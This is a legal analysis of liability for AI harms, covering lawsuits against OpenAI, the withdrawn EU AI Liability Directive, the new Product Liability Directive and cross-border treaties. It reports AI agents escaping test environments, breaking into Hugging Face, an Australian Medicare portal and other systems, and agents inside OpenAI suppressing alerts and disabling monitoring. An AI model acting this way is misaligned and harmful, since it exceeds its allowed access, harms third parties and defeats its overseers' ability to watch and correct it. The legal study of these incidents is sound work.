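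The nuisance count is vulnerable because most of the alleged victims are individual users or people whom users attacked. OpenAI can argue, as the lead paint companies did in Rhode Island, that these are separate private injuries. Florida would have to prove that ChatGPT contributed to an effect on the public as a whole, such as a measurable rise in teenage addiction.

Florida's own courts have also been unsympathetic to such claims. In *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001), an appeals court rejected Miami-Dade County's suit against gun makers, calling it an attempt to regulate guns "through the medium of the judiciary". Florida can answer that a gun maker loses control of a gun when it sells it, but OpenAI can change ChatGPT's behaviour at any time.

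In July the suit reached Judge Aileen Cannon's federal court, where Florida asked her to return it to state court (Breckenridge, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). Florida had stated in its complaint that it was bringing no federal claims. The case went back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

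On 28 September Florida asked for a temporary injunction. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the injunction would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails. The request cites incidents in which OpenAI's systems broke into other organisations' servers and government websites, according to *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026).

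To get the injunction, Florida would normally have to show that it is likely to win and that waiting would cause irreparable harm. The part about minors follows naturally from the complaint, but the part about new models does not, because Florida sued six weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, over a chatbot that people in the state were using. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

### The eight states' suits

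Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. According to Boone, they allege that ChatGPT harms children and deceives adults by giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to kill themselves or others. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children and would keep improving them.

These are mainly consumer protection allegations. A state can usually win such a claim by showing that a company's statements were likely to mislead people, without proving that the public as a whole lost anything. Any of the eight that also relies on nuisance will, like Florida, have difficulty showing that many private injuries amount to a public one. Either claim could make chatbots safer for children, but would do little about stolen weights or agents that escape during tests.

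### California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in

California's suit is much closer to the catastrophic risks that liability scholars worry about. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it in San Francisco on 16 November against OpenAI's non-profit foundation and its main company. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges a public nuisance and violations of the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices.

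Under California's theory, the nuisance is the way OpenAI tests its models. OpenAI knew that its models could find new flaws in computer networks and sometimes took destructive or deceptive actions. It removed safeguards that its released models have and ran the tests in an environment with exploitable weaknesses. Bonta argues that this testing endangers anything connected to the internet, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from a company's experiments.

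He also alleges that the break-in was part of a pattern, because OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists other alleged targets, including RubyGems, which distributes code that many applications use, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. OpenAI has warned dozens of organisations that its agents entered their systems. Some of the agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

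#### What the court would have to find

A judge would have to decide whether these tests substantially and unreasonably interfere with a public right. Under California's Civil Code, a public nuisance must affect a whole community or a considerable number of people. OpenAI could argue that its agents entered the systems of particular organisations, which can sue for themselves, and that the public lost nothing.

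The state's best answer is the explosives example. The danger extends beyond the organisations already affected, since neither they nor OpenAI chose where the agents would go. But judges are reluctant to issue an injunction against a harm that is merely possible. The 80 incidents help to show that the danger is continuing, but their number gives little indication of how serious each one was. If most were trivial, a judge may doubt that the next one would threaten a hospital or a power grid.

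In other respects California has an easier case than governments had against the makers of guns and opioids. OpenAI was running the agents itself, so no customer or criminal came between the company and the harm. The state also isn't asking a judge to redesign a product on the market. OpenAI would find it harder to call the suit an attack on a lawful business, since no law authorises a company to let its software break into other people's computers.

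California also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring. This claim does not depend on a public right. A judge would compare OpenAI's statements with its conduct, including whether it had the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework called for. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that California alleges it did not. OpenAI could reply that a description of its safety goals was not a guarantee.

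#### What California wants

The state wants an injunction, an order to abate the nuisance, the profits from the practices it challenges, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would come to $400,000. Penalties for deception could be much larger if the court counted each misleading communication as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over misleading marketing of pelvic implants, after a judge had counted the company's communications individually.

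The profits would be difficult to calculate because a test earns nothing by itself. The injunction could matter most. A judge might order OpenAI to isolate its test environments, monitor them continuously and report escapes. Such an order would resemble the care SB 1047 would have required. But the judge would have to work out the details with experts and then supervise a technology that changes every few months.

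OpenAI told Boone that since the break-in it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misbehaving agents. It also promised to keep working with Bonta's office. If the safeguards work, OpenAI can argue there is no longer a nuisance to abate. Bonta can respond by pointing to OpenAI's admission in October that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring.

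OpenAI also says the suit singles it out. Other labs do have the same problem, but that is a weak defence, because a factory cannot keep polluting a river just because its neighbours do too. It does raise the question of whether one judge should set rules that the rest of the industry would probably feel obliged to follow.

Bonta's office also subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and alleges that the company handed over mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents. If OpenAI volunteered the figure of 80 incidents, the suit may discourage other developers from volunteering similar figures, unless courts force companies to hand over such records.

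### The non-profits' suits

On 29 September, before California sued, a public interest law non-profit sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The non-profit argues that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control and "straightforwardly violated California law" by failing to control them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

On 12 November, four other non-profits, including the Irreplaceable Education Fund and Public Citizen, filed a far more ambitious suit against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under the Unfair Competition Law. They want a court to halt development of the most advanced models. Much of their evidence consists of the companies' own statements, such as executives' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

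Public nuisance law is an awkward fit for private plaintiffs suing over extinction risk, because they need an injury different in kind from everyone else's, and human extinction would affect everyone in the same way. It therefore makes sense for them to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law instead. *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* describes that law as deliberately broad enough to cover new kinds of unfair conduct.

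Private plaintiffs, unlike Bonta, can sue under that law only if they lost money or property because of the conduct they challenge. The non-profits may be able to rely on *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), in which California's supreme court held that an organisation can sue if it diverted staff time to deal with an unfair practice. They would have to show that they spent the time responding to these companies' practices rather than preparing the lawsuit.

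Plaintiffs would then have to persuade a judge that developing frontier models is unlawful or unfair. One test of unfairness compares the harm to consumers with the benefits of the practice, so the judge would need to weigh an uncertain chance of catastrophe against the value of AI to medicine, science and business. An executive's warning is evidence that the company takes the risk seriously, but it doesn't establish how large the risk is. California judges can also decline to use the state's unfair competition law to settle complex questions of economic policy, and whether to stop an industry is a clear example of such a question.

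California is asking for much less than the non-profits are. A judge could order OpenAI to test its models safely without deciding whether anyone should build them. The non-profits must persuade a judge that no available precaution is enough, which resembles the argument for calling frontier AI abnormally dangerous.

As of 6 December, no court appears to have ruled on whether an AI developer's conduct is a public nuisance or whether frontier development is an unfair business practice. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after they receive a complaint, so the two November suits are unlikely to produce a significant ruling before 2027.

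## The EU AI Liability Directive from proposal to withdrawal

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 and formally withdrew it in October 2025. The directive would have helped people harmed by AI prove that someone had been careless. Each of the European Union's 27 member states has its own tort law. A directive sets out what national laws must achieve and lets each state choose the wording, whereas a regulation applies directly in every state.

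### Parliament's request for strict liability

Only the Commission can propose EU laws of this kind, but members of the European Parliament can ask it to. The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) asked for a regulation that would make operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable. Axel Voss, a centre-right German member, steered it through Parliament, where it passed by 626 votes to 25.

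An operator could be the company using the system or one supporting it in the background, such as a developer hosting a model. Neither could have escaped liability by proving that it took care or by blaming the system's autonomy. Operators would also have had to carry insurance.

The European Parliament's draft capped an operator's liability at €2 million for deaths and injuries and €1 million for property damage and some other losses. Everyone harmed by the same operation of the same system would have shared those sums. If an AI system caused a blackout that killed 120 people, their families would have received an average of at most about €16,700 per death. The combined cap of €3 million is also less than the $10 million cost of Ramakrishnan's basic safety programme, so this liability alone would not have led a developer to pay for the programme.

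The draft compared operators to car owners, and its liability caps are better suited to harm on the scale of a car crash than to a catastrophe. For larger disasters, it encouraged member states to set up temporary compensation funds.

### The Commission's smaller proposal

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), published two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, left out strict liability and compulsory insurance because the Commission reasoned that AI products able to endanger the general public were not yet widely available. The Commission planned to reconsider both measures five years after the deadline for member states to write the directive into national law.

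The Commission had received 233 responses to a public consultation. Consumer groups, academics and individual citizens strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance, while most businesses called strict liability disproportionate. Businesses also warned against making defendants prove their innocence. The Commission therefore proposed keeping each country's negligence law, usually called fault-based liability in Europe, and making two parts of a victim's case easier to prove.

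#### Disclosure of evidence

Article 3 of the proposed directive dealt with evidence about high-risk AI systems (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496*). The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, sets safety duties for these systems, which include some that help run electricity grids.

Under the proposed directive, a victim would first have asked the company for its records. If it refused, she could have gone to court, even before suing for damages, provided she had enough facts to make her claim plausible. The judge could then have ordered the company to preserve and disclose whatever evidence was necessary and proportionate, while protecting trade secrets.

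If a defendant company disobeyed a court order to disclose evidence, the judge would have presumed the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove. The company could still have rebutted that presumption. Refusing to disclose evidence before a court ordered it would not have triggered the presumption.

#### The presumed causal link

Article 4 addressed the problem that Weil raised about American negligence law, which is that a victim may be unable to show how a developer's carelessness affected its model. A court would have presumed this link if three conditions held:

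- the defendant had breached a duty directly intended to prevent this kind of damage
- the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced what the AI system did
- the victim had proved that the system's output, or its failure to produce one, caused the damage

A victim claiming against the provider of a high-risk system would have had to show a breach of particular AI Act duties, such as those on training data, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity. A provider's failure to file paperwork with a regulator would not have been enough.

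The presumption had further exceptions. If the system was high-risk, the defendant could avoid the presumption by showing that the victim had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. If the system was not high-risk, the presumption applied only when the court considered proof excessively difficult. People using AI for private purposes were usually exempt. A defendant subject to the presumption could still rebut it, for example by showing that its mistake could not have caused the damage.

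### One blackout claim

Suppose a software company builds a grid-control system on a frontier developer's general-purpose model. The system misreads a faulty sensor and cuts power to a region. A man suffers brain damage when his home ventilator loses power. He suspects that nobody tested the system with bad sensor data.

| What he must establish | Ordinary fault law | With the directive, against the software company | With the directive, against the model's developer |
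|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | He needs evidence that the companies may not have to give him | A court can order disclosure and presume a breach if the company disobeys | A disclosure order is doubtful, because the model is not itself a high-risk system |
| The carelessness affected the system's command | He must prove it | The court presumes it if it is reasonably likely, unless he could prove it himself | The court presumes it only if proof would be excessively difficult |
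| The command cut the power, and the power cut injured him | He must prove it | He must prove it | He must prove it |

If the disclosed records showed that the software company had skipped the test, he could argue that it had breached its duty to make the system robust. A court would probably presume that the breach affected the command. The company could reply that its records gave him enough evidence to prove the link without a presumption, so he might still need to pay an expert to analyse them. The Commission hoped this exception would encourage companies to keep and disclose good records.

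His case against the model's developer would be harder, even though the flaw might be in the model. In 2024 the Commission updated the proposal to match the final AI Act. The version circulated by the Council of the EU, which represents member governments, still limited disclosure to high-risk systems and had no special rule for general-purpose models.

The directive would have done even less for the families in the outbreak case. Its preamble excluded damage caused by a person who acted on an AI system's information or advice. The Commission thought causation was no harder to prove in such cases than in cases without AI. That is true when a driver follows bad directions, but causation is harder to prove when terrorists use a model to fill gaps in their knowledge.

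The directive also required no insurance, so it would not have changed the incentives of a judgment-proof developer.

### Two years without an agreement

Parliament paused work on the directive while it negotiated the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute (2023) used the delay to argue for strict liability for general-purpose systems and for including open-source AI, whether commercial or not.

Parliament's legal affairs committee then commissioned a study to review the Commission's analysis. The study, Hacker's *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules* (2024), criticised the Commission for examining too few options and for its thin cost-benefit analysis of strict liability. It recommended covering general-purpose AI and other "high-impact" systems, and replacing the directive with a regulation on all software. Linklaters' *Tackling AI liability* reports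 that the study also raised the neglected option of combining strict liability with caps.

Philipp Hacker, a German law professor, had once preferred narrower rules, arguing that general-purpose models should face high-risk rules, including liability, only in specific high-risk uses (Hacker 2022). Under that approach, the developer in the blackout case might be liable for a model used to control a grid, but not for one that escaped during a test of its hacking skills.

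Few governments shared Hacker's ambitions. According to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, diplomats were indifferent to the proposal. LexBlog adds that many countries doubted they needed it, because the EU was also extending its product liability rules to software. In July 2024 Voss worried about overlap between the two laws, but thought the product liability rules had enough "loopholes" to justify continuing with the proposal.

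Parliament was divided too. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the internal market committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary and wanted the legal affairs committee to recommend rejecting it. Governments had held only preliminary discussions, but Poland, which chaired their meetings in the first half of 2025, was interested in continuing.

### Why the Commission withdrew it

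On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced in its annual work programme that it planned to withdraw the directive, citing "no foreseeable agreement". It confirmed the decision at a meeting on 16 July, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025), and published the formal notice on 6 October.

Some critics blame the United States and the technology industry for the withdrawal. The announcement followed a summit in Paris at which Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* says technology companies had been pushing for simpler rules. Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* also mentions pressure from big technology companies, but says the directive was "always on shaky ground".

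Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) also points out that the proposal was in trouble before the summit. The governments' indifference supports the Commission's explanation, and Vance's speech came too late to account for much of that indifference. But "no foreseeable agreement" was a prediction, since governments had barely begun to negotiate. The Commission was also trying to simplify EU law to make European companies more competitive, which gave it a reason to abandon an unpopular proposal instead of fighting for it.

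Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave another reason for the withdrawal, arguing that the directive would have led to different rules in different countries, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). In 2022 the Commission had promoted the directive as a way to prevent such differences. Virkkunen had a point, because states could have kept rules more favourable to victims, but withdrawing the directive leaves all 27 separate bodies of tort law in place.

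### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU did adopt its products liability reform, Directive 2024/2853, in October 2024. Member states must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a directive from 1985 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A model already on the market by that date stays under the old rules unless its developer later modifies it substantially.

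A victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A developer can also be liable for faulty updates and for failing to provide security updates while it controls the software (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

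The new law took over much of what the AI Liability Directive would have done. Courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence if the victim has a plausible claim, and this applies to any product, not just high-risk AI. A court must presume a defect if the defendant doesn't comply with such an order, if the product violates a relevant safety requirement, or if it obviously malfunctions during foreseeable use. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or causal link, the court must presume it once the victim shows that it is likely. Defendants can rebut all these presumptions.

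The man with the ventilator would therefore have a better claim under this law than under the withdrawn directive. He could sue the software company without proving carelessness, and could also sue the model's developer if a defect in the model made the system defective. If a hacker had exploited a flaw to cause the blackout, the company would still owe him full compensation.

#### The state-of-the-art defence and open-source software

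A developer can escape liability by proving that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control was not enough to discover the defect. This defence could excuse behaviour that no available test would have revealed, but it should not excuse a known danger that developers cannot fix. For example, a developer that had published warnings about models escaping control would struggle to argue that the danger was undiscoverable.

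Member states can remove this defence for particular kinds of product if the public interest justifies it. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025) criticises the EU for retaining the defence, because it brings questions of fault back into a supposedly strict regime.

The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model's weights for research would probably be exempt, but a company that builds the model into a commercial product would not. A frontier developer might struggle to show that its release was non-commercial if it used the model to attract paying customers. People harmed by an exempt model can still sue for negligence under national law.

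#### Which losses count

Only individuals can claim. They can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and data loss, but not for property or data used only for work. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand would be liable for harm to people but not for money the agent lost. If a blackout closed every factory in a region, the factories' owners would need another legal basis to recover their losses.

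The new directive does not cap a producer's liability. The 1985 law had let states limit total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products with the same defect to €70 million, a small sum in a mass-casualty disaster. But like the withdrawn proposal, the new directive does not require insurance.

In the outbreak case, the families would have to show that the chatbot was defective, and they could argue that the public is entitled to expect a chatbot not to coach terrorists. The developer could reply that the directive does not treat information as a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that a newspaper was not liable under the 1985 law for printing dangerous advice about treating pain with grated horseradish. A chatbot is software as well as a source of information, so that ruling does not settle the question.

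The law would not help victims of an agent that escaped during internal testing, because a developer is not liable for a product it has not placed on the market or put into service. Hugging Face could not have claimed under the law, both for that reason and because it is a company.

#### Missed deadlines

Some victims may have to wait for the new rules. Austria is almost certain to miss the deadline. Its government consulted on a draft until 12 November but had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky.

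An EU directive does not normally give one private party a claim against another until the member state has put it into national law. Judges must interpret existing law to fit the directive where they can, but they cannot rewrite that law. If a state misses the directive's deadline, an injured person may therefore have to rely on the older rules or sue the state for its delay.

### Calls for strict liability since the withdrawal

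Andrea Bertolini, an Italian law professor, wrote his 2025 study for the legal affairs committee, which had asked what the EU should do about AI liability. He considered four options: withdraw the directive, keep it unchanged, give it a clear fault rule for high-risk AI, or make it a strict liability law. He ranked withdrawing the directive above keeping it unchanged, because the unchanged version would offer victims little, confuse courts and get in the way of a better law.

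Bertolini preferred strict liability for high-risk systems, ideally in a regulation. Victims would sue a single operator, the business that controls the system and profits from it. The operator could then recover money from other companies. He cared more about compensating victims cheaply than about deterrence. He found no evidence that product liability had made companies spend more on safety, and thought safety regulation and reputation mattered more.

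His proposal suits frontier AI less well than it suits the ventilator patient, who would not have to work out which company was at fault. A terrorist who downloaded a model and ran it himself would be the person in control. A hacking test inside a developer's laboratory does not resemble the uses that the AI Act classes as high-risk.

The break-in at Hugging Face revived the debate. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October parliamentary debate in which Socialists and Greens called for a new liability act. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that if a phone charger explodes, "we hold the manufacturer liable for damages." She wants a law that covers testing and development as well as finished products.

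Her comparison is slightly out of date, because the new Product Liability Directive will treat AI software much like a charger once the software is on sale. Her point about testing is stronger, because the directive leaves a gap in how it covers testing. Even OpenAI's chief executive has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. Virkkunen has also said the act is enough to deal with autonomous agents. In an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said that Voss and the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei were among the members who saw gaps in the law.

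The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models in August 2026, and it is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' break-ins. It can fine companies, but the fines do not compensate victims. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the EU has postponed the act's duties for many high-risk systems by 16 months. Victims would have had to show a breach of those duties to use the withdrawn directive's presumption against providers, so adopting the directive on time would not have helped them much yet. The Commission does not appear to have proposed a replacement.

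## Liability across borders

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website while looking for figures on medical spending. The developer was American and had no contract with the website's operator. If a break-in like this killed people, their families would need to know which country's courts would hear their claims and whether they could collect any damages.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password, read some program files and created a small test file. OpenAI says it found no evidence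 that the agent reached patient records.

OpenAI discovered the breach in August and reported it on 10 September by emailing an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, counts 84 days from the break-in to the warning. Stone also asked what the investigation had cost the government, and nobody could say. OpenAI has apologised and set up an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

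### Where Australia could sue

Australia does not appear to have sued OpenAI, but it could do so at home or in California. Australian courts can usually hear a claim against a foreign company over harm done in Australia. They will send the case elsewhere only if the company shows that Australia is a clearly inappropriate place for it. They would normally apply the law of the place where the wrong happened, which here is probably Australia.

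That could help with Hugging Face's problem of recovering purely financial costs. In 1999 Australia's High Court let potato growers sue a company that had supplied diseased seed to a neighbouring farm. The growers' own crops were healthy, but they lost their export market because a rule barred potatoes grown near an outbreak. The court stressed that the growers could not have protected themselves. A government would find it harder to argue that it could not have protected its own website.

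Australia could sue in California under the federal computer-crime statute, which also lets victims seek compensation. Foreign governments can sue under the statute, and a plaintiff needs only $5,000 in losses, which can include the cost of investigating a break-in. Hugging Face could try the same claim, which would avoid the dispute over whether OpenAI owed it a duty of care.

Plaintiffs would have difficulty showing that somebody accessed the computer intentionally. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) thinks they can meet this requirement and cites two cases. In 1991 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. In 2021 a trial judge let a car owner sue Porsche over a remote software update that did unintended damage. But the man designed his program to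 enter other people's computers, and Porsche meant to send the update, whereas OpenAI asked its agent for spending figures.

Australian prosecutors would similarly have to prove that OpenAI had intent or knowledge, because an AI agent cannot legally have either, as the lawyer Blaine Hattie explains in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare breach, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). On the July attack, experts quoted in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* see more potential in a civil case, where the burden of proof is lower.

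Stone points out that OpenAI holds most of the evidence. Even if Australia sued in its own courts, it could ask a federal court in California to order the company to hand over its logs.

### Whether OpenAI would have to pay

No treaty obliges American courts to enforce Australian judgments, but California courts generally enforce compensation awards from fair foreign courts that had jurisdiction over the defendant. Chevron has avoided paying a $9.5 billion pollution judgment from Ecuador because a New York judge found in 2014 that the plaintiffs' lawyer had obtained it by fraud. An ordinary Australian judgment should not face that objection.

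Fines are different, because American courts do not normally enforce another country's penalties. Australia plans to create an AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on developers, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). If a company refused to pay, Australia would have to rely on the company's assets and business in the country. Stone cites a commercial directory that puts OpenAI's Australian workforce at roughly 75. The threat of losing Australian customers would probably put more pressure on OpenAI than the seizure of its office assets there.

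### Bhopal

American courts do not always let foreign victims sue American companies. In December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killing thousands of people. Union Carbide, an American company, owned 50.9% of the Indian firm that ran the plant. The Indian government gave itself the exclusive right to represent the victims and sued Union Carbide in New York.

In 1986 the judge sent the case to India under *forum non conveniens*, a doctrine that lets a court decline a case that another country's courts are better placed to hear. The plant and most of the witnesses and records were in India. India then claimed $3.3 billion in its own courts but settled in 1989 for $470 million. That came to roughly $800 for each of about 570,000 successful claims, before interest. In 2023 India's supreme court refused to reopen the settlement.

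OpenAI is already using the same doctrine in the Tumbler Ridge suits, which it says belong in British Columbia. The argument is weaker for an AI developer than it was for Union Carbide, because the people who trained the model, their test results and the model's logs are mostly in California. A judge might still prefer to send thousands of foreign claims abroad. The victims' own government could also settle their claims cheaply, especially if it depended on the developer's country for trade or defence.

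### What one state owes another

Under international law, a government can also bring a claim against another government. The classic case concerns a private smelter in Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes damaged farms and forests in Washington State. Canada agreed to arbitration and paid $428,000 in all. In 1941 the tribunal ordered controls on the smelter and declared that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes serious damage by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury.

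#### When a company's conduct counts as its government's

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the general rules on state responsibility in 2001. A company's conduct counts as the state's if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, if it exercises governmental powers, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own. The International Court of Justice reads "control" narrowly. In 1986 it held that arming and financing rebels in Nicaragua did not make the United States responsible for everything they did. A government contract with a developer would therefore not be enough to make the state responsible for the developer's conduct.

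The Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* notes that there is no suggestion Washington ordered the Medicare intrusion, so it was not an American act in this sense. It would have been one if soldiers had been using the agent. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* adds that a state can also be responsible earlier, if it develops or buys a system without ensuring that the system complies with international law.

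Private victims may be worse off if the conduct is attributed to a government, because foreign states are immune from many lawsuits. In 2017 a federal appeals court dismissed an American's suit against Ethiopia over spyware on his computer, partly because the hacking had begun abroad. After the dismissal, he could seek redress only through diplomacy.

#### The duty to prevent harm

A state can also be responsible for its own failure to control a company. Under a second text that the Commission adopted in 2001, a state should require prior authorisation for lawful but hazardous activities, assess their risks and warn the countries that might be harmed. The United States does not license frontier models, so Canada could cite this text if the epidemic in the outbreak case crossed the border. But the text covers only harm through "physical consequences", which would include the spread of a pathogen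 but probably not an agent reading files in Australia.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses human rights law to argue that a state's duty to protect life extends to AI threats that begin on its territory and harm people elsewhere, including threats from systems that humans no longer control. It draws on an opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights about environmental damage. The United States has never accepted that court's jurisdiction and has long denied that its main human rights treaty obligations apply to people outside its territory.

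Getting a ruling from the International Court of Justice would be hard, because the court can decide a dispute only if both states have consented, and the United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s. A state that won compensation would not necessarily pass it on to victims.

In 2006 the Commission therefore adopted principles on compensation. Under these, states should make the operator of a hazardous activity strictly liable, require it to carry insurance, and ensure that more money is available if the insurance is not enough. Foreign victims should have the same access to courts as local ones. The principles are not binding, but several older treaties have similar rules.

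### Treaties that fix who pays

| Treaties | Basis of liability | Who pays | Cap | Fund | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Liability Convention (1972) | Strict for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight; fault for damage in space | The state that launched the object, even for a private company | None | None | One formal claim, which Canada settled for half of what it asked |
| Nuclear conventions (from 1960) | Strict | The plant's operator | Each state sets one, above a treaty minimum, and some set none | Governments contribute under some of the treaties | Paid foreign victims of Chernobyl nothing |
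| Oil spill conventions (from 1969) | Strict, with a few exceptions such as war | The tanker's owner and its insurer, then oil importers | Depends on the ship; up to about $1 billion with all the funds | Yes, paid for by companies that receive oil by sea | The funds have dealt with about 150 spills since 1978 |

The only formal claim under the space liability convention followed the crash of Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, which scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978. Canada spent about C$14 million on the search and clean-up and claimed C$6 million of it. The Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981 without admitting liability. If two governments disagree about the amount, the convention makes a commission's decision binding only if both have agreed to be bound.

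The nuclear conventions work like Price-Anderson across borders and give jurisdiction to the courts of one country, usually the one where the accident happened. The Soviet Union had joined none of these conventions when Chernobyl exploded in 1986. Radioactive rain contaminated crops and livestock across Europe, and West Germany, Sweden and Britain had to compensate their own farmers. None of the three brought a formal claim against the Soviet Union, although the Soviet Union and its successor states paid benefits to evacuees and clean-up workers at home. Soviet membership would not have helped much, because one convention then required operators to cover only $5 million. A 1997 revision raised that to the equivalent of roughly $400 million.

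Far more victims have received compensation under the oil conventions, which began after the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off England in 1967. Owners of large tankers must carry insurance, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. If that money runs out, or the owner is exempt or insolvent, the international fund pays up to a further limit. The limit can be much too low. When the *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, €171.5 million was available, but Spanish courts later put the damage at about €1.6 billion.

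### What an AI treaty would need

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* argues that liability systems confined to single countries cannot deal with AI harms that cross borders. It outlines a global compensation scheme that borrows strict liability, channelling of liability to one party, and shared funds from nuclear power and other fields. Trout's plan for American developers could also become a treaty fairly easily, since its rule that only the developer is liable comes from the international nuclear system. Both proposals are outlines, and most of the hard drafting remains.

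A treaty would first have to define the events it covers. That is harder for AI than for radiation or oil spills, which are easy to recognise, because an "AI catastrophe" could be an epidemic, a blackout or a wave of fraud. Drafters could borrow the ARCH Act's thresholds, which would exclude the Medicare breach. They would also have to decide whether to add up deaths from different countries. If an attack killed 40 people in each of three countries, the total would pass a threshold of 100 deaths, but no single country's count would.

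Victims would have to connect the harm to a model. The international oil spill fund pays for "mystery spills" when victims can prove that the oil came from a ship but not which ship. An AI fund could similarly pay once victims proved that an attack depended on some frontier model. This would help most with models whose weights are published. But the fund could not make the developer at fault pay, so it would do little to deter harm. For hosted models, developers would have to preserve their logs and show them to an international investigator, who might learn trade secrets or details of a military system.

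If developers and their cloud partners spent $500 billion a year on AI and paid 1% of that into a fund, it would take 20 years to collect $100 billion, about half the damage in Ramakrishnan's example. The treaty could instead require companies to pay after a disaster, as Price-Anderson does, or require governments to guarantee the rest. Governments could pay more, but taxpayers would then be insuring the developers.

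### Consent and flight

An AI liability treaty would need the agreement of the states that host the developers, above all the United States and China. The United States joined the space convention and one of the nuclear treaties but did not join the oil conventions. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Congress passed its own law in 1990, which let U.S. states impose stricter liability. It might have similar reasons to reject an AI treaty with a low liability cap. A host state also has little to gain from a treaty if most of the likely victims live elsewhere, though foreign developers could also cause harm in the United States.

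Developers could also move to a country outside the treaty. Shipowners have long registered tankers in countries with lax rules, and the oil conventions address this by obliging member states to require proof of insurance from any large tanker entering their ports, wherever it is registered. Members of an AI treaty could likewise refuse to let a developer sell to their citizens without insurance. That would be a strong threat if the European Union, Japan and other large markets joined, and they would not have to wait for the United States or China.

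The threat would not work against a company that published its model's weights and sold nothing, or one whose agents escaped into a country where it had no customers. Australians harmed by a Chinese company's model, for example, might win in an Australian court but find that the company had no assets in Australia to collect. The model also would not have to enter the country through a checkpoint like a port.

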